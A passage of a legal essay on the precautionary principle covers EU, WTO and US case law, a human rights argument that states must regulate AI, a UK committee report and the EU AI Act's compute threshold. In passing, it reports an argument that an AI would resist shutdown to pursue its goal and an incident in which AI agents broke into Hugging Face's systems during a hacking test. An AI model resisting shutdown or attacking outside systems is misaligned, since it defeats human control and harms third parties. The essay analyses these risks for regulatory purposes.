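The rule against acting on purely hypothetical risks excludes the far-fetched catastrophes in Manson's objection. For a frontier AI model, a regulator could probably satisfy the *Pfizer* test with an experiment in which novices who used the model got further with a dangerous laboratory procedure than novices who didn't. A mere suspicion about more capable models would not be enough. In cases between these two, the court left regulators considerable freedom.

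The scientific committee's opinion was the most awkward evidence for the ministers. The court held that they could depart from it, because scientists have expertise but no democratic responsibility for deciding how much risk society should accept. But the ministers had to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion, and the court accepted that they had done so. They relied partly on reports by international and national bodies that had recommended ending this use of antibiotics. On the same day, the Court of First Instance upheld the ban on another additive, bacitracin zinc, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), even though the committee had given no opinion on that substance before the ban.

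Critics object that this lets politicians disregard their own advisers in the name of precaution. The objection has some merit, but the alternative would be to treat a finding of no *immediate* risk as reason enough not to act. Antibiotic resistance can build up for years before doctors notice it, and by then it may be hard to reverse.

The ministers' power to ban virginiamycin came from a 1970 directive on feed additives, not from the precautionary principle. The directive allowed an additive only if it did not adversely affect human or animal health at the permitted dose, and it let the EU withdraw one that no longer met this condition. Without the precautionary principle, Pfizer could have argued that the ministers needed proof of an adverse effect before they withdrew its product. The principle let them act without that proof, but they were still applying a health condition that lawmakers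 had already set.

### Proportionality and the Commission's six tests

The Commission, the EU's executive, had meanwhile tried to make the use of precaution more predictable. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), precautionary measures should be:

- proportional to the chosen level of protection;
- non-discriminatory;
- consistent with similar measures already in force;
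- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
- subject to review as new scientific data arrive;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the evidence that a fuller risk assessment needs.

A European Commission (2000) press release presents these as a guard against governments using precaution to disguise protectionism. The Communication explains to companies and courts how the Commission understands its own precautionary actions, though it isn't legislation.

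The effect of proportionality, which looks like the strictest of these tests, depends on what the measure has to be proportional to. The Commission compares the measure with the *chosen* level of protection, and it calls judging what risk is acceptable "an entirely political responsibility". A ban is easily proportionate if ministers will accept almost no additional resistance to antibiotics, but they may have to settle for monitoring if they will accept a moderate increase. A ban can fail the test for being harsher than the ministers' own goal requires, but the test doesn't determine what that goal should be.

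The examination of costs and benefits gives some protection against a regulator considering only a product's harms. It covers the consequences of doing nothing and non-economic considerations, such as whether a measure would work and whether the public would accept it. But the Commission adds, following the courts, that health takes precedence over economic considerations, which makes a company's lost revenue a weak argument against a measure that protects health. This priority doesn't settle a conflict between two dangers to health, such as the harm a medicine may do and the illness it may cure.

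In *Pfizer*, the court applied the EU's general rule that a measure must suit its aim, be the least burdensome suitable option, and not impose disadvantages out of proportion to the aim. Pfizer thought the ministers should have waited for studies that were under way. The judges answered that farmers didn't strictly need growth promoters because they could raise animals by other methods, at some extra cost to themselves and to consumers. The ministers had also required the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000. Critics say the judges gave too little weight to the dangers of the ban itself, since farmers who stop using growth promoters may have more sick animals and treat them with other antibiotics.

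The Commission was cautious about using the principle to shift the burden of proof to producers. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the Communication, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. Regulators acting on precautionary grounds may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but they have to decide this case by case and can't extend the requirement to every product.

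### Slimming pills and an "autonomous" principle

The strongest judicial statement in favour of the standalone view comes from *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), which the regulator lost in the Court of First Instance. The case concerned amphetamine-related appetite suppressants that doctors had prescribed for obesity for many years. In 1995 Germany warned of primary pulmonary hypertension, a lung disease that is usually fatal. An international study established a causal link between the disease and appetite suppressants, and the EU's committee on medicines found that the risk rose when treatment lasted more than three months. Patients lost only 2 to 5 kg on average and regained the weight as soon as they stopped taking the pills. In 1996 the committee still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the Commission kept the pills on the market with new information for doctors.

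In March 2000 the Commission reversed its position and ordered member states to withdraw the obesity drugs. It had no new data on their dangers or benefits. Doctors had come to agree that obesity treatments should be judged by whether they worked in the long term, and the committee applied that standard to the same studies.

The manufacturers sued and won. In their ruling, the judges called precaution an "autonomous principle" and defined it as a "general principle of Community law" that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests ahead of economic ones.

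They derived this from several articles of the EC Treaty, the EU's founding treaty at the time. Article 174 made precaution a basis of environmental policy and listed human health among that policy's objectives. The other articles didn't mention precaution. Article 3 committed the Community to contribute to a high level of health protection, Article 153 concerned a high level of consumer protection, and Articles 6 and 152 required the institutions to build environmental and health protection into all their policies. The court reasoned that precaution applies to all the institutions' activities because they are responsible for protecting health, safety and the environment in all of them.

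The principle is therefore "autonomous" in a limited sense. It applies in fields where no legislator has mentioned it, but it does so because the institutions already have a responsibility to protect people. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court called it "the corollary" of the rule that public health comes before economic interests. On the court's own reasoning, then, precaution outside environmental policy gets its legal force from prior commitments to protection.

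The Commission lost because it lacked the power to act. It had used a procedure for medicines that the EU had authorised jointly, and the court held that the procedure didn't cover these pills. The decisions therefore had no legal basis, although everyone agreed that the drugs carried a risk of fatal disease. EU institutions have only the powers that member states confer on them in the treaties, and a general principle such as precaution can't add to them. When the Commission appealed, the Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 solely because the Commission lacked this power. The statements about precaution are influential, but neither court needed them to decide the case.

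The lower court added that the withdrawals would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had the power to order them. Under the medicines directive, authorities had to withdraw a drug that "proves to be harmful" or lacks therapeutic effect. The court read this in light of the precautionary principle, so an authority didn't have to prove harm. It needed only "solid and convincing evidence" that could reasonably raise doubts about the drug, even if the scientific question remained open. But because the manufacturer had already proved its case to get the drug authorised, the authority needed new evidence, and a change of medical opinion about old data didn't count.

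This is a sensible compromise between the versions of the principle. Before a medicine reaches the market, its maker must prove that it works and is safe. While the authorisation lasts, the burden is on the authority, but it does not have to prove harm. The judges also noted that keeping a drug available when there is no solid evidence against it can benefit health, because doctors need a range of medicines to choose from. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator withdraw an approved model if new tests cast serious doubt on its safety, but not merely because experts had become more worried about the old results.

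### How far the EU supports the standalone view

The argument for the standalone view is stronger in environmental policy. Article 174 listed the precautionary principle separately from the principle of preventive action, and its replacement does the same. Member states put precaution in the treaty, so it binds the institutions directly, as the seabed mining regulations bind sponsoring states.

They can also point out that the directive on feed additives might exist only because voters were cautious. But the judges' stated reason for extending precaution beyond the environment was that public institutions are responsible for protection. EU governments reasoned similarly when they endorsed the broad lines of the Commission's Communication. Their resolution, published by the news agency Agence Europe, begins with the responsibility of public authorities to ensure a high level of protection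 of health and the environment.

It is less clear that this responsibility amounts to a *duty* to prevent harm, because a high level of protection is a goal, and the institutions decide how high. The court also defined precaution as "requiring" authorities to act, but in the next paragraph it held that they "may" act without waiting for the risk to become fully apparent. The two statements are compatible if an authority first chooses how much risk to accept and must then act when it seriously suspects that a risk exceeds that level. Even so, the obligation is to the public in general, more like a trustee's mandate than a duty owed to any particular patient or consumer.

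Courts can also test legislation against the precautionary principle. In *Blaise*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2019, activists stood trial in France for damaging containers of glyphosate weedkiller. They argued that the EU's pesticide regulation was too weak to satisfy the principle. The court agreed that the legislature had to comply with the principle when it wrote the rules, but found nothing that made the regulation invalid. *Fact or Fiction*, a commentary on the case, examines how the court tested the regulation. In theory, judges could strike down a law that took too few precautions, so the principle does more than help them interpret statutes. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, describes it as an "inner limit" on the broad discretion of EU institutions. Such a limit presupposes that someone has already conferred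 the discretion, as the EU did for frontier models through the AI Act.

### Hormones in beef and the duty to assess risk

The EU's principle carries less weight in trade disputes. In the 1980s the European Communities banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, which exported such meat, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the WTO's treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, each member may choose its own level of protection but must base its measures on a risk assessment.

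Europe argued that precaution had become a general rule of international law, so a government could act without worldwide scientific agreement. The United States called precaution an "approach" rather than a principle, and Canada called it an emerging principle. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in such disputes, thought it unnecessary and "probably imprudent" to decide who was right. It found that precaution, whatever its status elsewhere, did not override the treaty's requirement of a risk assessment, and that the treaty did not list precaution as a justification for measures that would otherwise break the rules.

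The judges still left precaution some influence. They found it reflected in each member's right to choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide, and in Article 5.7, which lets a government adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. Europe chose not to rely on that article, probably because it wanted a permanent ban. The judges also thought anyone weighing the evidence should remember that responsible governments commonly act with prudence where people might die. And they held that the United States and Canada had to present enough evidence that the ban broke the rules before Europe had to prove its case.

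Europe still lost because its studies indicated that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not examine the risk from residues in meat when farmers followed good practice. The Appellate Body also held that the uncertainty that always remains, because science can never prove complete safety, is not the kind of risk a government has to assess. This is close to the bar on hypothetical risks in *Pfizer*. The main difference is that the EU courts read precaution together with a responsibility to protect Europeans, whereas the trade judges read it together with a duty to trading partners not to restrict imports without an adequate assessment. The trade treaty did not oblige Europe to protect anyone from hormones, so precaution had no protective duty to strengthen.

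The ruling could be enforced only through trade measures. Europe kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States and Canada to impose retaliatory tariffs. A state can thus keep a precautionary measure after losing such a case if it accepts the tariffs.

### Lead in petrol

American federal law has no general precautionary principle, so a regulator can act before harm is proven only if the statute it administers allows it. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in annual steps, from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.5 grams by 1979.

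Everyone knew that lead was poisonous in large amounts, but it was uncertain how much harm came from exhaust fumes. People also took in lead from food, water and old paint, so the agency could not isolate petrol's contribution or identify anyone poisoned by petrol alone. It concluded that the fumes added to lead levels that were already close to dangerous for many people, especially children in cities, and so presented "a significant risk of harm".

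Refiners and makers of lead additives, including the Ethyl Corporation, argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. They won at first, but the court vacated that decision and reheard the case with all its judges, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the limits by five votes to four.

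Judge Skelly Wright based his opinion on the meaning of "endanger". A person can be in danger without ever coming to harm, so a statute against endangerment allows an agency to act before harm occurs. He explained that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a smaller chance of a greater harm may count as much as a larger chance of a smaller one. The agency could therefore assess the risk and, if it was significant, act under this "precautionary statute". It could draw reasonable conclusions about the danger from many imperfect studies, without needing a single decisive one.

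Wright used the word "precautionary" to describe what Congress had enacted. He never suggested that the agency could have limited lead without the Clean Air Act. *Precautionary Controls*, a comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, observes that he worked hard to present the agency's uncertain prediction as a normal subject of judicial review. Courts were uneasy about such forward-looking decisions even when fairly specific statutory authority supported them. In 1977 Congress removed much of the doubt by changing the Act's wording to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

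Wright's majority also gave "great deference" to the agency's reading of the statute. That part of the reasoning would carry less weight now, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. American legislators who want an agency to act before proof of harm therefore have more reason to write that authority into the law.

### Benzene at work

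Four years after the lead case, another agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), tried to act early on benzene and failed. Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA limited it to 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air, and in 1978 moved to cut the limit to 1 ppm.

OSHA had little evidence that benzene harmed workers at 10 ppm. The Environmental Law Reporter's 1980 summary of the Benzene case calls that evidence "sketchy at best". OSHA relied instead on a general policy for carcinogens, which was the burden-shifting version of precaution. Because scientists had not identified a safe level of benzene, the agency assumed that there was none unless industry could prove otherwise, and it set the limit as low as companies could feasibly achieve.

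In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which had the most support on the winning side but not a majority of the court. The law required safety standards to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. Stevens concluded that before OSHA could set a new limit, it had to find that workers faced a significant risk at the existing one. He found that OSHA had exceeded its power by instead making industry prove that a safe level existed.

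The plurality illustrated what "significant" meant with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it. The plurality left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between these odds, which differ by a factor of a million. It also allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them.

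Stevens and two other justices went further on the burden of proof. According to the US Supreme Court's summary of their opinion, OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at 10 ppm presented a significant risk. On a strict reading, this test treats a suspected danger very differently from an established one. Suppose scientists think there is a 30% chance that exposure at 10 ppm kills one worker in 100, and a 70% chance that it is harmless. The average risk to each worker is then 0.3 × 1/100, or 3 in 1,000, which is three times the figure that the plurality thought a reasonable person might consider significant. Yet OSHA would lose, because the exposure is more likely than not harmless. An agency could more easily defend the limit under Wright's approach, which combines probability and severity.

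Four dissenting justices objected that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty, although Congress had passed the law to protect them. Later events give this objection some support. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, this time estimating that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above one in a thousand. The requirement of a significant risk delayed the limit by seven years without changing it. Defenders of the ruling can reply that the agency produced a much better justification because the court demanded one, and that the same demand would have stopped a costly rule if the danger had been trivial.

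The Benzene case is also a difficulty for the grounded view. Congress had passed the workplace law to ensure safe conditions for "every working man and woman in the Nation", which specifies the people to be protected more exactly than the EU's treaties do. Even with a strong mandate to protect identifiable people, the agency still couldn't act on thin evidence. The evidence an agency needs depends on how lawmakers wrote the mandate and how judges read it. Lawmakers can therefore add precaution to a protective duty or leave it out.

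### Who could go to court

In the antibiotic, slimming-pill, lead and benzene cases, companies or their trade groups complained that a regulator had done too much. People who think a regulator has done too little usually find it harder to get a court to hear them. Pfizer could challenge the virginiamycin ban directly because the EU court accepted that the ban affected it individually. A hospital patient who feared resistant bacteria would almost certainly have failed that test, since millions of others were in the same position. The activists in *Blaise* could question the pesticide rules only because France had prosecuted them.

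American law gave outsiders somewhat more leverage. The EPA issued its lead limits after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained a court order requiring the agency to decide within 30 days whether to regulate lead for health reasons. The court didn't tell the agency what to decide.

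## The argument that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI

In the lead and benzene cases, Congress had told an agency to protect people, and the courts decided how far the agency could go. Under human rights law, the duty to protect people falls on the state itself, so a state may breach that duty by having no law on dangerous AI. Druzin and colleagues, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI. Their argument covers only the risk of human extinction, which they think existing AI laws fail to address.

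### From precaution to the right to life

Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
2. It applies outside environmental law, to public health and to dangerous technologies.
3. AI may cause human extinction. Scientists disagree about whether this threat is real, but precaution is meant for such disagreements.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people's lives, including from private companies.
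5. This obligation covers grave threats even when the evidence is uncertain, because precaution is part of it.
6. States must therefore regulate AI now, without waiting for proof.

Druzin and colleagues say they base their argument on the precautionary principle, but the enforceable obligation comes from the right to life, in step 4. They turn to human rights law partly because it might be hard to find an international tribunal with the power to decide what precaution requires for AI, whereas human rights bodies already monitor states and hear complaints. They also regard the right to life as customary law, which binds even states that have signed no treaty containing it.

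In this argument, the right to life requires states to act and determines whom they must protect, while precaution affects how early they must act. Without precaution, states would still have to protect life, but perhaps only from dangers they can foresee. Precaution is a principle about uncertainty, and outside environmental law it would have no clear duty to modify if the right to life were removed. This supports the grounded view as a claim about what makes precaution legally binding.

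The right to life also forbids the state to kill people arbitrarily. This would cover a government's own military AI, but private companies, which build most frontier models, have no such obligation under international law. Under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, companies should avoid infringing people's rights, but the principles aren't legally binding. The argument therefore depends on the state having a positive obligation, which is a duty to act, in this case to stop other people or things from causing deaths.

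Druzin and colleagues point out that no scientific or military goal could justify the extinction of humanity, and they think this supports precautionary measures. But a state has to decide whether a goal justifies a risk of extinction. No amount of electricity would justify drowning a town, yet states permit dams that have a small chance of bursting. Druzin and colleagues still need to explain how large a risk of extinction is too large, or why no such risk is acceptable.

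### Whether states must regulate or merely may

On the strong reading of their argument, precaution itself requires states to act. The authors cite the word "shall" in the Rio Declaration and the seabed judges' view that ignoring plausible dangers breaches due diligence. They also cite Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who thought precaution could be understood as a potential obligation to act. They find it logical to make developers prove their models safe, since developers hold most of the information. But they concede that this version lacks sufficient international support.

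But Druzin and colleagues also allow a weaker interpretation, under which precaution justifies regulation without requiring it. States would mainly use this interpretation as a defence, for example if a country restricted an imported AI model and the exporting country complained that the restriction broke trade rules. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A government worried about extinction could make a similar argument, because some well-known AI researchers share the worry and others don't.

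On the weaker reading of the precautionary principle, the argument relies even more on the right to life, because the principle alone would leave a government free to do nothing. The conclusion that states *must* regulate then depends on whether human rights bodies require action against uncertain dangers.

### What human rights bodies have required

The European Court of Human Rights set a demanding standard in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot and wounded him and killed his father. The family argued that the police should have prevented the attack. The court held that the police had a duty to take reasonable steps if they "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person. It decided that the police hadn't had enough warning, so the family lost its claim under the right to life.

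A possible AI catastrophe would almost certainly fail this test, since it has no identified target and may not be immediate. But the court developed the test for cases where police must protect particular people from criminals. For dangerous activities, it instead requires states to have rules that protect the public in general. It took this approach in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), where a methane explosion at a rubbish tip near Istanbul had killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Druzin and colleagues explain that the rules must cover the licensing, operation, security and supervision of the activity, though each state has some freedom to choose its methods.

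This is a much better model for AI. According to the paper, the duty extends to dangers that haven't yet materialised, which is right in that the duty exists before anyone dies. But the case concerned prevention more than precaution, because experts had warned the Turkish authorities about methane at the tip two years before the explosion.

The court came closer to precaution in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009). A father and son lived near a gold mine that used cyanide, and in 2000 a dam there broke and polluted the local rivers. They claimed the pollution had worsened the son's asthma. The court didn't think they had proved this, but still found that Romania had violated their right to private and family life, because it hadn't seriously assessed the mine's risks or informed the public. The court cited the Rio Declaration's version of precaution in support.

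*Tătar* suggests that people can win without proving that a danger has injured them. But the ruling didn't rely on the right to life, and the accident had already shown that the mine was dangerous. The court also faulted Romania for failing to investigate the danger and inform people about it, and both requirements are modest. By analogy, the case gives much stronger support to a duty to have AI models tested and the results published than to a duty to ban them.

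*General Comment 36*, the Human Rights Committee's 2019 interpretation of the right to life, gives this argument its strongest support. The committee is the United Nations body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The comment requires states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and says that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. Its lead author, Yuval Shany, argued that a state can't protect life by intervening at the last minute and has to deal with the causes.

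The comment also endorses the precautionary approach, but only in a passage about climate change and other environmental harm. This revives the dispute about whether precaution applies to other dangers. Even Trouwborst, who had argued that precaution was already customary law, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it still applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that protecting people has always been one of the purposes of environmental law. The Rio Declaration, for instance, places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

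That reply explains why lawmakers might extend precaution to AI, but it doesn't show that they have. The paper's better argument is that courts should interpret human rights in a way that makes them effective, and that a right to life which ignored grave but uncertain dangers would offer little protection from them. This seems reasonable, but it is an argument for extending existing case law, since none of the cases the paper cites concerned AI or a threat of extinction.

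### An uncertain, future and worldwide danger

Their evidence of the danger is mostly expert opinion and theory. In a 2022 survey they cite, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also describe the argument that an AI system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal if it were off. A court might accept this as a plausible account of how AI could cause harm, but it is weaker than the evidence about methane in Turkey or cyanide in Romania.

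In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. A government would now struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen AI systems escaping their limits and attacking outsiders. The incident is only indirect evidence for the much larger harm of extinction. A lawyer would probably have a stronger case arguing that the state must protect people from AI that helps attackers target hospitals or develop biological weapons, because a court could more easily find those dangers reasonably foreseeable. Many of the resulting safeguards, such as testing and secure storage of models, would also reduce the risk of extinction.

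The European Court of Human Rights held in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to adopt adequate climate rules, including limits on its national emissions. An association of older Swiss women and four of its members had brought the case. The court rejected the argument that one country's share of the problem was too small to matter. The judgment makes it harder for a state to argue that a danger is too far in the future or too widely shared to concern human rights.

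But the scientific evidence on climate change was very strong. The court didn't decide whether Switzerland had violated the right to life, and it said this right would apply to climate change only if the threat was serious, genuine, sufficiently ascertainable, and close enough to the person complaining. *KlimaSeniorinnen* therefore helps address the fact that the danger from AI lies in the future and affects everyone, but it helps less with the uncertainty of that danger.

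Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) as evidence that a threat needn't be imminent. In that case, the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to life from sea levels rising over the next 10 to 15 years. However, the islanders who brought the complaint won only on their rights to family life and to their culture. They lost on the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them.

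A government could likewise say that it still has time to deal with AI. The authors would answer that there may be only one chance, because an AI system that can improve itself might go from below human intelligence to far above it in months or even minutes. If this is right, waiting until the threat is imminent would leave no time to regulate. But they acknowledge that the improvements might instead slow down and stop, so the legal case for acting early depends on another uncertain prediction.

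### Due diligence without a separate principle

Other lawyers have reached a similar conclusion without relying so heavily on precaution. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, argue that states must exercise due diligence when they develop or use AI and when others do so from their territory. They treat due diligence as a standard of conduct within a "patchwork" of duties to prevent, stop or redress different kinds of harm, including duties to protect other states, human rights and civilians in war. On their account, no single rule requires states to be diligent about AI in general.

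One of these obligations is the 1949 rule against knowingly letting others use a state's territory to violate another state's rights. Coco and Dias interpret "knowingly" to include what a state should have known. Their example is foreign groups that exploit social media recommendation algorithms to spread false information about an election. A state that should have known such a group was operating from its territory, and could have stopped it, would fail in its duty if it did nothing.

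The measures Coco and Dias propose for AI include impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. These resemble precautions, but most of the dangers they discuss were already well documented when they wrote the chapter in 2021, such as facial recognition that works worse on women and people who aren't white. Due diligence is enough for dangers like these, and precaution adds little. Precaution matters more for an AI system escaping human control, because a state could answer that it neither knew nor should have known this would happen. The two arguments are therefore compatible, since precaution would make the duties that Coco and Dias say states already have apply earlier.

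### Who could complain, and to whom

Even a sound argument that states must regulate AI is of limited use if nobody can bring a case. The European Court of Human Rights doesn't hear complaints from people who object to a law only on behalf of the public. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station wanted to challenge the renewal of its licence, but the court held that they hadn't shown that they faced a specific, grave and imminent danger. People worried about AI would find this even harder to show, because the threat is uncertain and applies to everyone rather than to them in particular.

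*KlimaSeniorinnen* offers a possible way around this. The four individual women failed to qualify as victims, but the court allowed their association to bring the case. A group concerned about AI might try the same approach, but it would have to persuade the judges to extend a rule that they justified by the special features of climate change.

A human rights claim over AI would also need a court with jurisdiction over the country that can regulate the company responsible. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that a state can be responsible for significant damage that activities on its territory cause to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights has been much less willing to accept such claims. On the same day as its *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment, it refused to let six young people in Portugal bring claims against 32 other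 countries over their emissions. People in Portugal could complain that their own government hadn't protected them from AI, but that government has little control over companies in California.

The main AI companies are in the United States and China, where international human rights remedies are weakest. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but it hasn't agreed to let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and it doesn't accept the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. China has signed the covenant but hasn't ratified it. Human rights tribunals do have jurisdiction over many countries, but few of those countries could stop the development of a frontier model.

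Otherwise, the obligation would work mostly through pressure. Druzin and colleagues expect states to care about their reputations, and they think the obligation would help campaigners as well as litigants. They also argue that if an AI system killed people without ending humanity, the state would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible. Developers couldn't use the system's unpredictability as an excuse, because they knew about it when they built the system. The prospect of prosecution would give companies a reason to be careful, but only where prosecutors were willing to act.

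### Certain benefits and speculative dangers

The American law professor John McGinnis thinks there is an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now to address a threat to humanity's existence. As Druzin and colleagues present his argument, the benefits of AI are substantial and certain, while experts disagree about whether there is any such threat. Regulation would delay the benefits, so governments should wait until they know more.

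The authors reply that international law requires precautions to be cost-effective, which is different from requiring their benefits to exceed their costs. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way of achieving a goal. If the goal is to keep AI systems under human control, a government should choose testing over a ban when testing would work as well, but it doesn't have to weigh the value of control against lost profits. They add that McGinnis relies on Sunstein's criticism of precaution, but Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

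This reply only partly succeeds. Cost-effectiveness helps a government choose between ways of reaching a goal, but McGinnis questions whether the goal is worth pursuing at all. Sunstein's exception also helps less than it seems to, since he has more recently stressed how much people would lose by eliminating the worst cases from AI. McGinnis's advice to wait makes sense if governments can still act once they know more, but the main worry about losing control of AI is that they might not be able to.

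Like the moral duty to prevent harm, the right to life doesn't settle this disagreement, because it also covers the people AI might save. The authors themselves mention that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life. Still, McGinnis's argument is much weaker against tests that cost little and delay a useful medicine by a few weeks than against a long halt to all AI development.

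### A British committee asks for a law

In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for much of the regulation that this argument would require, but mostly on the basis of different rights. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Many of its examples are harms that people already suffer, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. For these, the case for a law depends on a duty to prevent known harms and doesn't require precaution.

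The recommendations go further than those examples. According to *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the committee wants Parliament to ban the development of very powerful AI systems that may be able to evade human control. It also wants developers to obtain approval before releasing systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a regulator that can keep unacceptable systems off the market. The ban would be precautionary because it would apply to systems that *may* evade control. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said AI was developing so fast that its impact was "hard to accurately predict", but he wanted regulation to be proportionate and to focus on the greatest risks.

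The committee found a gap in British law that matches the one in international law. The Human Rights Act 1998 applies only to public authorities, as Mondaq explains, so it doesn't cover the private companies that do nearly all AI development. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can't demand access to them. The committee wants Parliament to give the institute statutory powers and require developers of powerful models to submit them for testing. But the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems AI raises weren't "insurmountable under the current legislation".

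Britain has also signed, but not ratified, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international treaty specifically about AI. The convention requires states to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, but it leaves the decision to them. This suggests that governments haven't yet accepted as strong a duty as Druzin and colleagues describe.

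A parliamentary committee can't compel the government to legislate. In its response, the government didn't commit to an AI bill, a new regulator or statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. In November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

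## The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU has gone further than Britain. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has imposed duties on the developers of the most capable models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since 2 August 2026. The duties apply before a model has hurt anyone, which makes the Act a good test of what precaution adds to an AI statute.

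### How a model comes under the rules

The strictest rules cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

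The duties can apply to a model before anyone has shown a harmful effect. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

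A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply. Compute used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic training data also counts towards the threshold.

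In Recital 111, the legislators call compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and acknowledge that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that companies plan and reserve compute well ahead. This gives compute a practical advantage over test results, because a provider can know that a model will cross the threshold before the model exists. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

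A model just above the 10²⁵ compute threshold may fall far behind the leading models as they improve, yet still carry the presumption. Better training methods may also produce a dangerous model below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, though it was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

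A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must concern the model's capabilities. For example, a company might show that it wasted much of its compute on a poor training method and that its model performs far worse than the leading models on standard tests.

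This presumption shifts the burden of proof to the provider, but failing to rebut it has milder consequences than under the burden-shifting version of the precautionary principle. The provider may still sell its model, but it has to take more care.

### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

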